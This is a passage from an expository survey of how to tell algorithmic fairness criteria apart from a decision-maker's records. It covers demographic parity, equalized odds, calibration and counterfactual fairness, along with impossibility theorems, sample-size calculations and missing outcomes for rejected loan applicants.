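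Yeom and Tschantz also argue that neither predictive parity nor calibration prevents disparity amplification. For example, the lender with a c of 0.25 has calibrated scores, and its borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups, but it accepts everyone in Group A and half of Group B. The acceptance rates differ by 50 percentage points, while the base rates differ by only 20.

### Stable by-products and explicit criteria

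One reply to the economists is that an observer may not need to know the aim behind decisions to predict them. To predict a lender's decisions from its pursuit of profit, the observer must know the lender's costs and beliefs, which may not be possible to tell apart from the records. An observer can predict that an accurate model's scores will be calibrated by assuming only that its developers will keep training it well on suitable data. A lender whose staff have never heard of calibration could therefore follow it, and not merely satisfy it, at least across the populations where its model stays accurate.

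Other by-products are much less stable. The cut-off lender satisfied demographic parity only because of who applied and what a default cost, and it would no longer satisfy it if c rose to 0.7. The economists' objection is strongest in cases like this, where the lender met the criterion by coincidence and the observer took it to be the lender's policy.

Some institutions also adopt a criterion deliberately, though not always for reasons of fairness. Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, US regulators compare groups' rates of favourable decisions and treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination. An employer that adjusted its hiring whenever the ratio fell too low, purely to avoid lawsuits, would still be following a loose form of demographic parity. Lawmakers have considered other criteria. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues,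 2023) mentions a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates from algorithms used in pretrial release decisions, though it never became law.

Patty and Penn describe a case in which such a concern overrode an institution's usual method. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and no Black candidates qualified. Fearing a lawsuit over the disparity, the city ignored the results and promoted nobody. Twenty firefighters who had passed then sued, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that the city had acted illegally. An observer who assumed that New Haven simply wanted to promote the best scorers would have wrongly predicted that it would use the results.

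## Whether counterfactual fairness and the group criteria imply different decisions

An institution that deliberately adopts a fairness criterion could choose counterfactual fairness instead of a group criterion. An observer could detect this choice only if counterfactual fairness leads to different decisions from the group criteria, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, one of the group criteria. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither criterion implies the other.

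### From counterfactual fairness to demographic parity

Kusner and colleagues had already linked the two criteria in an appendix to their 2017 paper. In their car insurance example, suppose that a driver's preference for red cars (X) depends on group membership (A) and aggressiveness (U), while accidents (Y) depend only on aggressiveness:

X = αA + βU
Y = γU

If the insurer predicts accidents from both car colour and group membership, ordinary linear regression gives:

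predicted accidents = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The second term cancels the influence of race on colour and leaves only aggressiveness. The insurer therefore has to use race in its formula to stop race from affecting its prices. Since aggressive driving is equally common in both groups, the predictions also have the same distribution in each group, which is demographic parity.

Kusner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two conditions hold. First, every background trait behind the prediction can be worked out from the person's file and group, as the insurer can work out aggressiveness. Second, anything else the prediction uses is independent of group among people with the same background traits.

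Rosenblatt and Witter need only one condition, which is that the background traits are equally common in every group. Applied to a lender's decisions, their proof runs:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D(A←b) = 1 | A = a) = P(D(A←b) = 1 | A = b) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The first step averages counterfactual fairness over all the files in Group A, so the group's acceptance rate would stay the same if everyone in it had belonged to Group B. The second step uses the condition about traits, which is that if Group A's members had belonged to Group B, they would have looked just like the people already in it. The last step holds because setting the attribute to b changes nothing for people in Group B.

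An observer who finds unequal acceptance rates can therefore rule out counterfactual fairness, as long as group membership is independent of people's background. This independence can easily fail when some people never enter the data. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, prove for the models they study that counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity only if the selection process preserves this independence.

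Suppose that half of the people in each group are steady earners, and that a lender accepts every steady earner who applies and nobody else. Everyone in Group A applies, but in Group B three-quarters of the people without steady earnings are too discouraged to apply. Steady earners then make up 50% of Group A's applicants and 80% of Group B's. If group membership has no influence on who earns steadily, the lender's decision about each applicant doesn't depend on their group, yet the acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points.

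The argument that Berkeley's admissions were not counterfactually fair depends on a similar condition, because Bhadane and colleagues assume that no hidden factor is linked to an applicant's sex. If the men and women who chose to apply differed in some hidden way, the unequal admission rates would not be enough to rule out counterfactual fairness.

### From demographic parity to counterfactual fairness

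Rosenblatt and Witter's other theorem goes in the opposite direction. It states that anyone can turn a predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one, and the new predictor gives everybody the same prediction as before. The proof has two steps:

1. Treat the predictor's output as a background trait of each person. Demographic parity makes this "trait" equally common in both groups, as the condition requires.
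2. Define a new predictor that simply reports the trait. Changing someone's group does not change their background traits, so it cannot change the new predictor's output.

In the history where employers steer Group A into offices and Group B into manual jobs, the decisions on the two hundred loan applicants satisfy demographic parity, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group. The proof fails here because it assumes that "accepted by the lender" is a trait applicants would keep if their group changed.

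Silva calls this mistake reification, or treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter partly recognize the problem. They say they start with only a predictor and may build any causal model they like, and they accept that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone else has specified the model. But an observer wants to know what would have happened to the actual applicants, and cannot choose the facts about them. The freedom to choose a model also counts against the theorem, as Silva points out, because a critic could pick a different model that fits the data equally well and under which the same predictor is unfair.

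Some later work nevertheless accepts the theorem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the equivalence as proven and cites it as an argument against counterfactual fairness as a definition of fairness.

### How often the decision would flip

Silva's counterexample works even if background traits are equally common in both groups. A lender scores applicants on a single feature by subtracting their group's average and dividing by their group's standard deviation. The scores then have the same distribution in both groups, so any single cut-off satisfies demographic parity. For simplicity, let the feature follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each group, so the score equals the feature.

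Each applicant also has a counterfactual score, the one they would have had in the other group. Let ρ be the correlation between actual and counterfactual scores. For an applicant who scores s, the counterfactual score follows a bell curve with mean ρs and variance 1 − ρ².

If ρ is 0.5, someone who scores 1 has a counterfactual score with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. Suppose the lender accepts everyone above 0. This applicant gets a loan, but the cut-off is only 0.5 / √0.75 = 0.58 standard deviations below the mean of their counterfactual score. There is therefore about a 28% chance that the lender would have rejected them had they belonged to the other group. Other correlations give very different answers:

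| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of the opposite decision for someone who scores 1 | Share of all applicants who would get the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 100% | 100% |

The lender's records are the same in every row. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would not reveal the correlation ρ, because it would show each person in only one group. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed outcomes, changing ρ changes the average counterfactual for almost everyone but leaves the observable data unchanged.

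De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes an imaginary randomized trial in which average health is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5. At a dose of 6, she would have scored 6.9 if patients keep their rank, 12.6 if the ranks reverse, and 8.0 on average if patients' scores at the two doses have a correlation of about 0.6. All three answers fit the trial. De Lara considers the choice between them arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and proposes a way to state it separately from the assumptions that experiments can usually test.

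Many causal models make this choice implicitly. The insurance equation above adds the group's influence to a fixed personal trait, so everyone keeps their rank within the group and ρ is 1. Silva notes that no experiment could distinguish such an equation from one in which the personal trait varies with the group.

If ρ is 1 and the lender accepts the highest scorers in each group, demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness in this example. Both assumptions are necessary. If ρ is 1 but the lender accepts the top half of Group A and the bottom half of Group B, the decisions satisfy demographic parity, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

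Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiments suggest that methods can satisfy parity and still rank members of the same group differently. They compared six ways of predicting law students' results. One, from Kusner and colleagues, estimates each student's underlying knowledge. Two others find a student's position within their group, defined by race and sex, and assign the prediction at the same position in the whole population. All three produced predictions with no detectable difference between groups, but the knowledge-based method ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the other two.

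Rosenblatt and Witter found this surprising. Silva's example shows how it can happen. Demographic parity fixes the distribution of scores in each group, but not who gets which score. Silva also warns against reading much into the rankings, because the law school data are noisy enough to make any ranking unstable.

### Parity among people with the same ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study how a school might predict students' grades from coursework, when coursework depends on ability, gender and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. They prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability.

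This requirement is stricter than overall parity. The trait lender accepts people with some trait only from Group A and people without it only from Group B. It meets demographic parity but would fail this requirement if the trait were ability.

An observer who could measure ability could test for counterfactual fairness by comparing decisions about equally able people. The theorem assumes that one can work out ability exactly from the coursework and gender, and Generali Lince and colleagues take the formula as given. They say people could estimate the formula in practice, but any estimate would depend on a further model of how ability affects coursework.

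The equivalence also depends on how one treats luck. Generali Lince and colleagues keep a student's ability fixed and draw new values for luck under both the actual and the counterfactual gender. Suppose that ability and luck each account for half of the variance in Silva's feature, that neither depends on the group, and that the file also records ability. Drawing new luck then gives a correlation of 0.5 between an applicant's feature values in the two groups, so a third of applicants would get the opposite decision in the other group.

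This lender is not counterfactually fair by Silva's calculation, but it is by Generali Lince and colleagues' definition, because equally able people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. A third of applicants would also get the opposite decision if they stayed in their own group and only their luck changed, which gives some support to the second definition. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about the lender, including ρ, and still disagree about whether it is counterfactually fair.

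### When counterfactual fairness matches other group criteria

Courts sometimes ask for evidence about the counterfactual when only group statistics are available. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a case about the death penalty in Georgia, the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough to prove discrimination without evidence that race had played a part. Anthis and Veitch discuss the case and try to connect the two kinds of evidence by working out which group criterion a counterfactually fair predictor would satisfy.

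They divide a person's file into a part that group membership influences and a part that it does not. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only the unaffected part. How this part relates to the group and the outcome depends on how bias entered the data:

| Source of bias | Example | What follows | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police are more likely to record crimes by one group, though both groups offend equally | The unaffected part is independent of the group | Demographic parity |
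| Selection on the outcome | The data cover only people who had lab tests, which are more common among the sick and the wealthy | The unaffected part is independent of the group among people with the same outcome | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | Whether someone becomes a bank's customer depends on their finances and their group | The outcome is independent of the group among people with the same unaffected part | Calibration |

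The lender with discouraged applicants is a case of selection on predictors, so its decisions could be counterfactually fair without meeting demographic parity.

Anthis and Veitch claim that the match holds in both directions, so an observer who knows the source of bias can test for counterfactual fairness with an ordinary group statistic. They assume that group membership shares no hidden cause with the other variables and doesn't affect the true outcome. The second assumption rules out the history in which employers underpay Group B, because lower pay makes people in that group less likely to repay.

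They also assume faithfulness, meaning that no influences cancel each other exactly. But Silva observes that adjusting a score by group to reach demographic parity creates such a cancellation, because the adjustment offsets the group's influence on the file. The assumption is therefore least reliable when a lender is deliberately following demographic parity.

The match with calibration can also fail for yes-or-no decisions. Anthis and Veitch define calibration in terms of such decisions, but in their proof they condition on the whole unaffected part of the file, which contains more information than a decision does. Suppose that people's chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups and that group membership has no influence on them. People in Group A with a chance below 0.2 never apply, and people in Group B with a chance above 0.8 go to another bank. The lender accepts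 everyone from 0.5 upwards, so its decisions are counterfactually fair, but the people it accepts repay 75% of the time in Group A and 65% in Group B, again because of infra-marginality. The match does hold for a score equal to the chance of repaying.

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on the Adult income data, using an invented group that contained half of the people. They let the group influence one item in the file, then introduced each kind of bias in turn. To build a counterfactually fair predictor, they averaged an ordinary model's predictions with the group set to each of its two values. It left these gaps between the groups, in percentage points:

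| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.06 | −81.58 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.21 | −0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

The matching gap in each row is below half a percentage point, and the others range from 8 to 82 points. Anthis and Veitch built the data to fit their causal diagrams, so the experiment tests the theory only where its assumptions hold and doesn't show which diagram describes a real bank's records. An observer would need to know which one does, because a lender's meeting equalized odds and failing demographic parity is evidence for counterfactual fairness if the bias comes from selection on the outcome, but evidence against it if the bias comes from measurement error.

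A lender that wanted only accurate predictions in the wider population could also choose the counterfactually fair predictor. In the experiment with selection on the outcome, the ordinary model was more accurate on the biased data (87.7% against 86.1%), but the counterfactually fair model was more accurate on data without the bias (86.6% against 85.7%).

### What causal criteria force a decision-maker to do

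Counterfactual fairness can also require decisions that few institutions would make. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their scores in varied ways, so an applicant might have had any other score if their race had been different. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, the college must then give every applicant the same chance of admission, however well prepared they are.

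The proof is short:

1. Find the file with the highest chance of admission. Suppose the chance is 80%.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires this to equal the average chance across all the files that the applicant might have had in the other group. No file has a chance above 80%, so every file in the other group must have a chance of exactly 80%.
3. Everyone in the applicant's own group might also have had one of those files. Their average chance in the other group is 80%, so their actual chance must be 80% too.

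A college with places for a quarter of its applicants would have to admit each applicant with 25% probability. If the file also included age, and race had no influence on age, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

The college could still use test scores if a change of race would move everyone's score by the same number of points. It would then set the cut-offs for each race that many points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think real effects are rarely so uniform.

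The exception is ρ = 1 in Silva's example, where a counterfactually fair lender can make the same decisions as one that follows demographic parity. If ρ is between −1 and 1, a lender that sees only the group and this one feature has to decide by lottery to be counterfactually fair, while the demographic-parity lender can still choose the highest scorers. The two lenders would then be easy to tell apart, although the observer would have to assume the value of ρ. The lottery result also depends on comparing a person's actual file with the counterfactual ones. Generali Lince and colleagues instead draw new luck on both sides of the comparison, which would give the lender more freedom.

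Silva treats counterfactual fairness as a rule about what information a prediction may use, not as a complete policy for allocating loans or college places. On this view, an institution can add other goals, such as a minimum intake of disadvantaged students. This is a reasonable defence of the criterion, but it makes the criterion harder to detect from decisions. A college could rank applicants by a counterfactually fair prediction and then adjust its offers for other reasons, and the records would show only the final offers.

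Nilforoshan and colleagues also study causal versions of the group criteria. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, compares groups' admission rates among people who would graduate if admitted, and separately among people who would not. The paper considers colleges that value both graduates and diversity, whatever weight they give to each. For almost every population, if a policy satisfies counterfactual fairness or counterfactual equalized odds, all of these colleges would prefer the same alternative policy among those available. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, dropping the causal constraint allowed the college to have both more graduates and a more diverse class.

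For counterfactual equalized odds, this is because the best policies for such colleges use one cut-off per group. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. With both cut-offs fixed, the admission rates among people who would not graduate will be equal only by coincidence. The same argument applies to ordinary equalized odds.

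Accurate prediction tends to produce calibration without anyone intending it, but a college that aimed only for graduates and diversity would almost never satisfy equalized odds exactly. Equal error rates in several large, varied populations would therefore be good evidence that someone was aiming for them, unless the college was admitting students by lottery. The theorem assumes that applicants' prospects vary smoothly, so it does not cover small sets of identical applicants like the two hundred, where error rates can easily match by coincidence.

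### Which criteria an observer can tell apart

Demographic parity and equalized odds are the easiest pair. If base rates differ and the lender does better than chance, no set of decisions can satisfy both, so the observer needs outcome data but no causal assumptions. For counterfactual fairness, the answer depends on what the observer may assume:

| Causal assumption | Can decisions separate it from demographic parity? | Can decisions separate it from equalized odds? |
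|---|---|---|
| Traits are equally common among both groups' applicants, people would keep their rank in the other group, and the lender takes the highest scorers | No | Yes, if base rates differ |
| Traits are equally common, but people's ranks could change, and the lender sees only the group and one feature that the group affects | Yes, unless both lenders hold lotteries | Yes, unless both lenders hold lotteries |
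| Bias comes from selection on the outcome, and Anthis and Veitch's other assumptions hold | Yes | No |
| Bias comes from selection on predictors, and the same assumptions hold | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the observer could distinguish a counterfactually fair lender from one that followed demographic parity or equalized odds, but probably not from one with no fairness criterion. Group membership adds nothing to a prediction based on the unaffected part of the file, so a lender that wants only accuracy has no reason to consider group membership. In Anthis and Veitch's experiment, the ordinary model and the counterfactually fair one were almost equally accurate on the biased data, at 86.59% and 86.58%.

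## How often the criteria coincide on real data

Researchers studying educational and employment tests showed in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once. Computer scientists have since proved many similar results, known as impossibility theorems. These theorems are usually a problem for people who want to satisfy every criterion, but they help an observer work out which one a decision-maker is following. If a lender exactly satisfies one of two incompatible criteria, the observer can rule out the other. This helps less when the two criteria require similar decisions, as they often do on real data.

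### Why exact criteria exclude each other

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) derive the main impossibility theorems from a simple fact about averages. They consider three criteria for scores: calibration, separation (a form of equalized odds), and demographic parity, which requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores.

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and satisfy equalized odds. Qualified people then have the same average score in both groups, m₁, and so do unqualified people, m₀. In a group with base rate p, the average score is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives:

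gap in average scores = (m₁ − m₀) × gap in base rates

If base rates differ, adding either of the other criteria has drastic consequences:

- Demographic parity makes the left-hand side zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. Qualified people score no higher on average than unqualified people.
- Strict calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0, which means the score is perfect.

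Demographic parity and strict calibration conflict even when equalized odds is not also required. Demographic parity requires the groups to have equal average scores, but strict calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, and the base rates differ.

del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, derive the same equation for yes-or-no decisions. It is the one from the discussion of disparity amplification, with the true and false positive rates as m₁ and m₀.

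Equalized odds and predictive parity usually conflict too, but not always. A lender satisfies both if it accepts half of the people in each group who would repay and rejects everyone else.

Weaker pairs of criteria can coincide. The decisions about the two hundred loan applicants satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity, although the base rates are 60% and 40%. Predictive parity can also coincide with either of them, but all three cannot hold together, because:

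true positive rate = acceptance rate × share of accepted people who are qualified / base rate

When two groups have the same acceptance rate and the same share of qualified people among those accepted, different base rates produce different true positive rates, unless the lender accepts no qualified people.

### Why no finite list is complete

Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is about criteria that require the average of some function of a person's file, such as their income, to be the same in both groups. Demographic parity is one such criterion, with the decision as the function. The theorem states that if the groups' files have different distributions, then however many of these criteria hold, at least one other is violated.

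For example, suppose everyone earns $10,000, $20,000 or $30,000. A third of Group A earns each amount, while half of Group B earns $10,000 and half earns $30,000. Both groups have the same average income, so a list with average income as its only criterion would show no difference between them, but adding the share of people who earn $20,000 would show one.

With three income levels, these two criteria are enough to establish that the distributions match. If a file can take infinitely many values, no finite list of criteria is enough. A list of m criteria puts m equations on the difference between the groups, and the requirement that each group's shares add up to 1 adds another. If we divide the possible files into m + 2 sets, we can always shift people between the sets in a way that changes the distribution but still satisfies all m + 1 equations. Real files have finitely many possible values,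 but a file with 20 yes-or-no entries has over a million, so a complete list would need over a million criteria.

In practice, a much shorter list of criteria can capture most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola studied the Adult income data, California income data, and COMPAS, the reoffending records that ProPublica used. Their criteria were the directions in which people's files vary most. To capture 90% of the squared difference between groups, they needed 12 criteria on Adult, 30 on the California data, and 2 on COMPAS.

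The theorem implies that a lender could satisfy every measure on an observer's fixed list, such as FairIRL's twelve, and still be following a criterion that isn't on it. But the observer would learn little about the lender from finding a violated criterion outside the list. The theorem constructs that criterion from differences between the groups' files, so it would exist even if the lender accepted everyone.

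The theorem matters less when the observer has only decisions, outcomes and groups, because comparing the two groups' true positive rates and false positive rates is enough to check equalized odds completely. The decision-maker's criterion is still hard to identify because any set of rates fits countless formulas, including arbitrary ones such as "Group B's acceptance rate must be nine-tenths of Group A's".

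### How small the conflicts can be

The impossibility theorems imply that the criteria conflict, but the conflict may be small. The signal, m₁ − m₀, measures how well the score separates qualified from unqualified people. If a score satisfies equalized odds, the groups' average scores differ by the signal times the gap in base rates. If it is strictly calibrated instead, people with the same outcome have different average scores in the two groups, and a weighted average of those differences equals (1 − signal) times the gap in base rates.

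The conflict that the theorems require between equalized odds and either calibration or demographic parity can't be larger than the gap in base rates. If base rates differ by four percentage points, the required conflict is at most four points. If base rates are equal, all three criteria can hold at once, but they don't have to. When prediction is nearly perfect, calibration and equalized odds both nearly hold, but demographic parity is violated by almost the whole gap in base rates.

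Matsui Smola and Smola's results make it possible to calculate the conflict on real data. For each dataset, they found the most informative decisions that satisfy equalized odds exactly. Multiplying the signal of these decisions by the gap in base rates gives the gap in acceptance rates:

| Data | Groups | Gap in base rates | Signal | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men and women | 19.9 points | 0.63 | 12.6 points |
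| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.31 | 4.0 points |
| California incomes | White and non-white people | 8.6 points | 0.64 | 5.5 points |

IBM's widely used AI Fairness 360 toolkit counts a gap of up to 10 points as fair. By that standard, the COMPAS and California decisions also satisfy demographic parity, and only the Adult decisions do not. COMPAS has the smallest gap because reoffending is hard to predict, even though its base rates differ by more than California's.

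With some tolerance, even criteria that the theorems declare incompatible can appear to hold together. Here is an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 400/1,000 = 40% | 10 points |
| Acceptance rate | 405/1,000 = 40.5% | 370/1,000 = 37% | 3.5 points |
| True positive rate | 290/500 = 58% | 250/400 = 62.5% | 4.5 points |
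| False positive rate | 115/500 = 23% | 120/600 = 20% | 3 points |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 290/405 = 71.6% | 250/370 = 67.6% | 4 points |

This lender satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity to within five percentage points, even though it makes many mistakes and the groups' base rates differ by ten points.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, investigated how often decisions can have similar true positive rates, false positive rates and shares of qualified people among those accepted across groups. They counted combinations of rates in steps of one percentage point and found 3,640 that worked with no tolerance for differences between groups, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

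Five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes, provided 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each combination, a solver searched for a set of people to select that would approximately meet all three conditions. It failed for only three combinations. Base rates near 50% made such a set easier to find. For example, the solver succeeded for commuting times by race, where base rates ranged from 49% to 69%, but failed for a German-language exam, where they were 27% in rural areas and 9% in cities.

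However, the solver had access to everyone's outcome when it selected people. In the main results, Bell and colleagues required it to include 30% errors to imitate an imperfect predictor, but it could still pick which errors to make, which a lender can't do. The experiment shows that suitable sets of decisions exist, but not how often a lender would produce one.

### Which gaps move together

Studies of trained models better show what happens in practice. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary model and two models designed to reduce bias on seven datasets, using 25 different splits of each. They calculated 26 fairness metrics and grouped them by how closely they were correlated.

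The metrics formed seven clusters. The gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates and false positive rates all fell into one cluster, while the gap used for predictive parity fell into another. With the toolkit's tolerance of ten points, the pass-or-fail verdicts were similarly divided:

| Criterion | Datasets where the ordinary model passed | Datasets with the same verdict as demographic parity |
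|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 of 7 | – |
| Equal opportunity | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Equalized odds | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Predictive parity | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Much of this pattern follows from how cut-offs work. If a lender lowers its cut-off for one group, it accepts more of that group's qualified and unqualified applicants, so the group's acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all rise. The share of accepted applicants who repay falls, because the additional applicants are worse risks than those already accepted.

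One of the bias-reducing methods, reweighing, shows how this could mislead an observer. It gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome become independent in the training data, which is closest in spirit to demographic parity. These are the median gaps on COMPAS, in percentage points:

| | Ordinary model | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 26.4 | 4.9 |
| True positive rate | 27.3 | 0.4 |
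| False positive rate | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| Share of accepted people who are unqualified | 4.0 | 13.8 |

An observer who chose the criterion with the smallest gaps would conclude that the reweighted model was following equalized odds. They could at least rule out predictive parity, because its gap more than tripled.

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) found that the correlations between 16 fairness metrics depend on the data and the type of model. They trained 1,000 models in each of 30 rounds, varying how many people from each group and with each outcome appeared in the training data. The correlations were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models. For a random forest, another flexible model, the correlation between the equalized odds and predictive parity gaps was only 0.02 on German credit data. If a lender uses more flexible models, its criterion could therefore be easier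 to identify, because the gaps would vary more independently.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight bias-reducing methods on five datasets. As in the earlier work, the gaps for demographic parity, equal opportunity and average odds were positively correlated across 256 combinations of method and task. The average odds gap is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so opposite gaps can cancel to zero even when equalized odds fails. The methods tended to raise both acceptance rates and true positive rates for disadvantaged groups and lower both for advantaged groups, which fits the explanation about cut-offs.

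Criteria that treat people as individuals may be easier to distinguish from group criteria. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compares group measures with individual measures, which capture how unevenly a system serves its users. No individual measure consistently ranked systems in nearly the same order as any group measure.

### When a fairness criterion changes nothing

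A fairness criterion can also leave decisions unchanged, as it did for the two hundred loan applicants. Finocchiaro (2024) found a similar result in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* after training simple models on real German credit data, either with no fairness requirement or with one of four penalties for unequal treatment. Good credit was more common among applicants aged 25 or over (73%) than among younger ones (58%), but the penalties made no significant difference to the measured gaps between the two groups.

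Finocchiaro explains that the average applicant in both groups is more likely than not to have good credit. A lender that wants accuracy would accept both, and so would a lender that also wants equal treatment. In data on heart disease, the base rates were 75% and 45%, on opposite sides of the 50% cut-off, and strong penalties reduced some of the gaps but also lowered accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because lenders judge individuals and not averages, but it suggests that an observer should look at where the base rates lie relative to the cut-off as well as how far apart they are.

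Finocchiaro also proves that some penalties never change the best decisions if the model is flexible enough. These include a penalty for miscalibration and one based on bounded group loss, the criterion of FairIRL's fourth expert. This may help explain why Blandin and Kash found no distinct pattern in that expert's weights.

### How many decisions the observer needs

Suppose a lender accepts 50% of one group and 55% of the other, and an observer wants to detect the difference. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of decisions needed from each group is approximately:

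n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. Each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no decision when the chance of acceptance is near one half, and 0.05 is the gap. Halving the gap quadruples the number of decisions needed, and detecting a one-point gap would take about 39,000 per group.

Testing some criteria takes larger samples because they apply to only part of each group. If 40% of applicants are qualified, detecting the same five-point gap in true positive rates takes about 3,900 applicants per group. The observer must also know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

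Many standard datasets are too small to distinguish the criteria reliably. The German credit data cover 1,000 people, of whom about 190 are under 25, so an observer could reliably detect a gap in acceptance rates between the age groups only if it were about 11 percentage points or more. Detecting the four-point gap from the COMPAS calculation would take roughly 2,450 people per group if acceptance rates were near 50%, and the COMPAS data, with 5,278 people in total, are barely large enough.

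It is even harder to tell which criterion the invented lender with 1,000 applicants per group is following. None of its four gaps is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the observer could not reject any of the criteria individually. The impossibility theorems imply that the criteria cannot all hold exactly, but they do not show which of them fails.

Failing to detect a gap also does not show that the rates are equal. If the true gap is zero, the observer would need about 1,710 decisions per group, by the same standards, to show that it is smaller than five points.

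Lenders rarely satisfy a fairness criterion exactly. If they did, more data would eventually distinguish the criteria, provided the criteria conflict in that population. Even a rule designed to satisfy a criterion exactly will miss slightly with new applicants, and institutions often allow some leeway. Under the four-fifths rule, for instance, acceptance rates of 50% for one group and 40% for another raise no warning.

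If the invented lender's four gaps stayed the same with a million applicants, the observer would know them almost exactly, but they would still be consistent with a lender following any of the four criteria with a five-point tolerance. A gap exactly at a known limit would be more informative, because a lender that gives up profit to meet a requirement has no financial reason to go further than it must.

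## What the observer must be able to see

Larger samples help only if the records contain each applicant's group, decision and outcome. Real records usually lack at least one of these, and what is missing determines which criteria an observer can still check.

### Outcomes of rejected people

A bank has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it rejects. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the bank's decisions select which outcomes, or "labels", enter the records. Demographic parity doesn't involve repayment, so an observer can estimate it directly, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. The observer can also check predictive parity, which concerns only accepted applicants. Checking equal opportunity or equalized odds requires knowing how many applicants in each group were qualified, including those the bank rejected.

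Suppose that the observer of the two hundred loan applicants has no outcomes for the hundred rejected ones. In Group A, 45 of the 50 accepted people repaid, and in Group B 30 of the 50 did. Among the 50 people rejected in each group, anywhere from none to all might have repaid:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate if no rejected person would have repaid | 45/45 = 100% | 30/30 = 100% |
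| True positive rate if every rejected person would have repaid | 45/95 = 47% | 30/80 = 38% |
| Actual true positive rate | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |

The gap could be anything from 53 percentage points in Group B's favour to 62.5 in Group A's. If the observer assumes that rejected people are no more likely to repay than accepted ones, both rates must be at least 50%, but the gap could still be as large as 50 points in either direction.

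Equalized odds is easier to rule out here, because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Both rates match only if 45 of the rejected people in Group A and 30 of those in Group B were qualified. The lender would then have accepted half of the qualified and half of the unqualified people in each group, as a lottery would. An observer who is confident that the lender did better than a lottery can therefore rule out equalized odds without knowing any rejected person's outcome, but cannot confirm or rule out equal opportunity.

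Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the people they accepted, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that evaluating a model on a population other than the one it will serve can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead derives the narrowest bounds on fairness and accuracy that the observed outcomes allow.

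### Judges who differ in leniency

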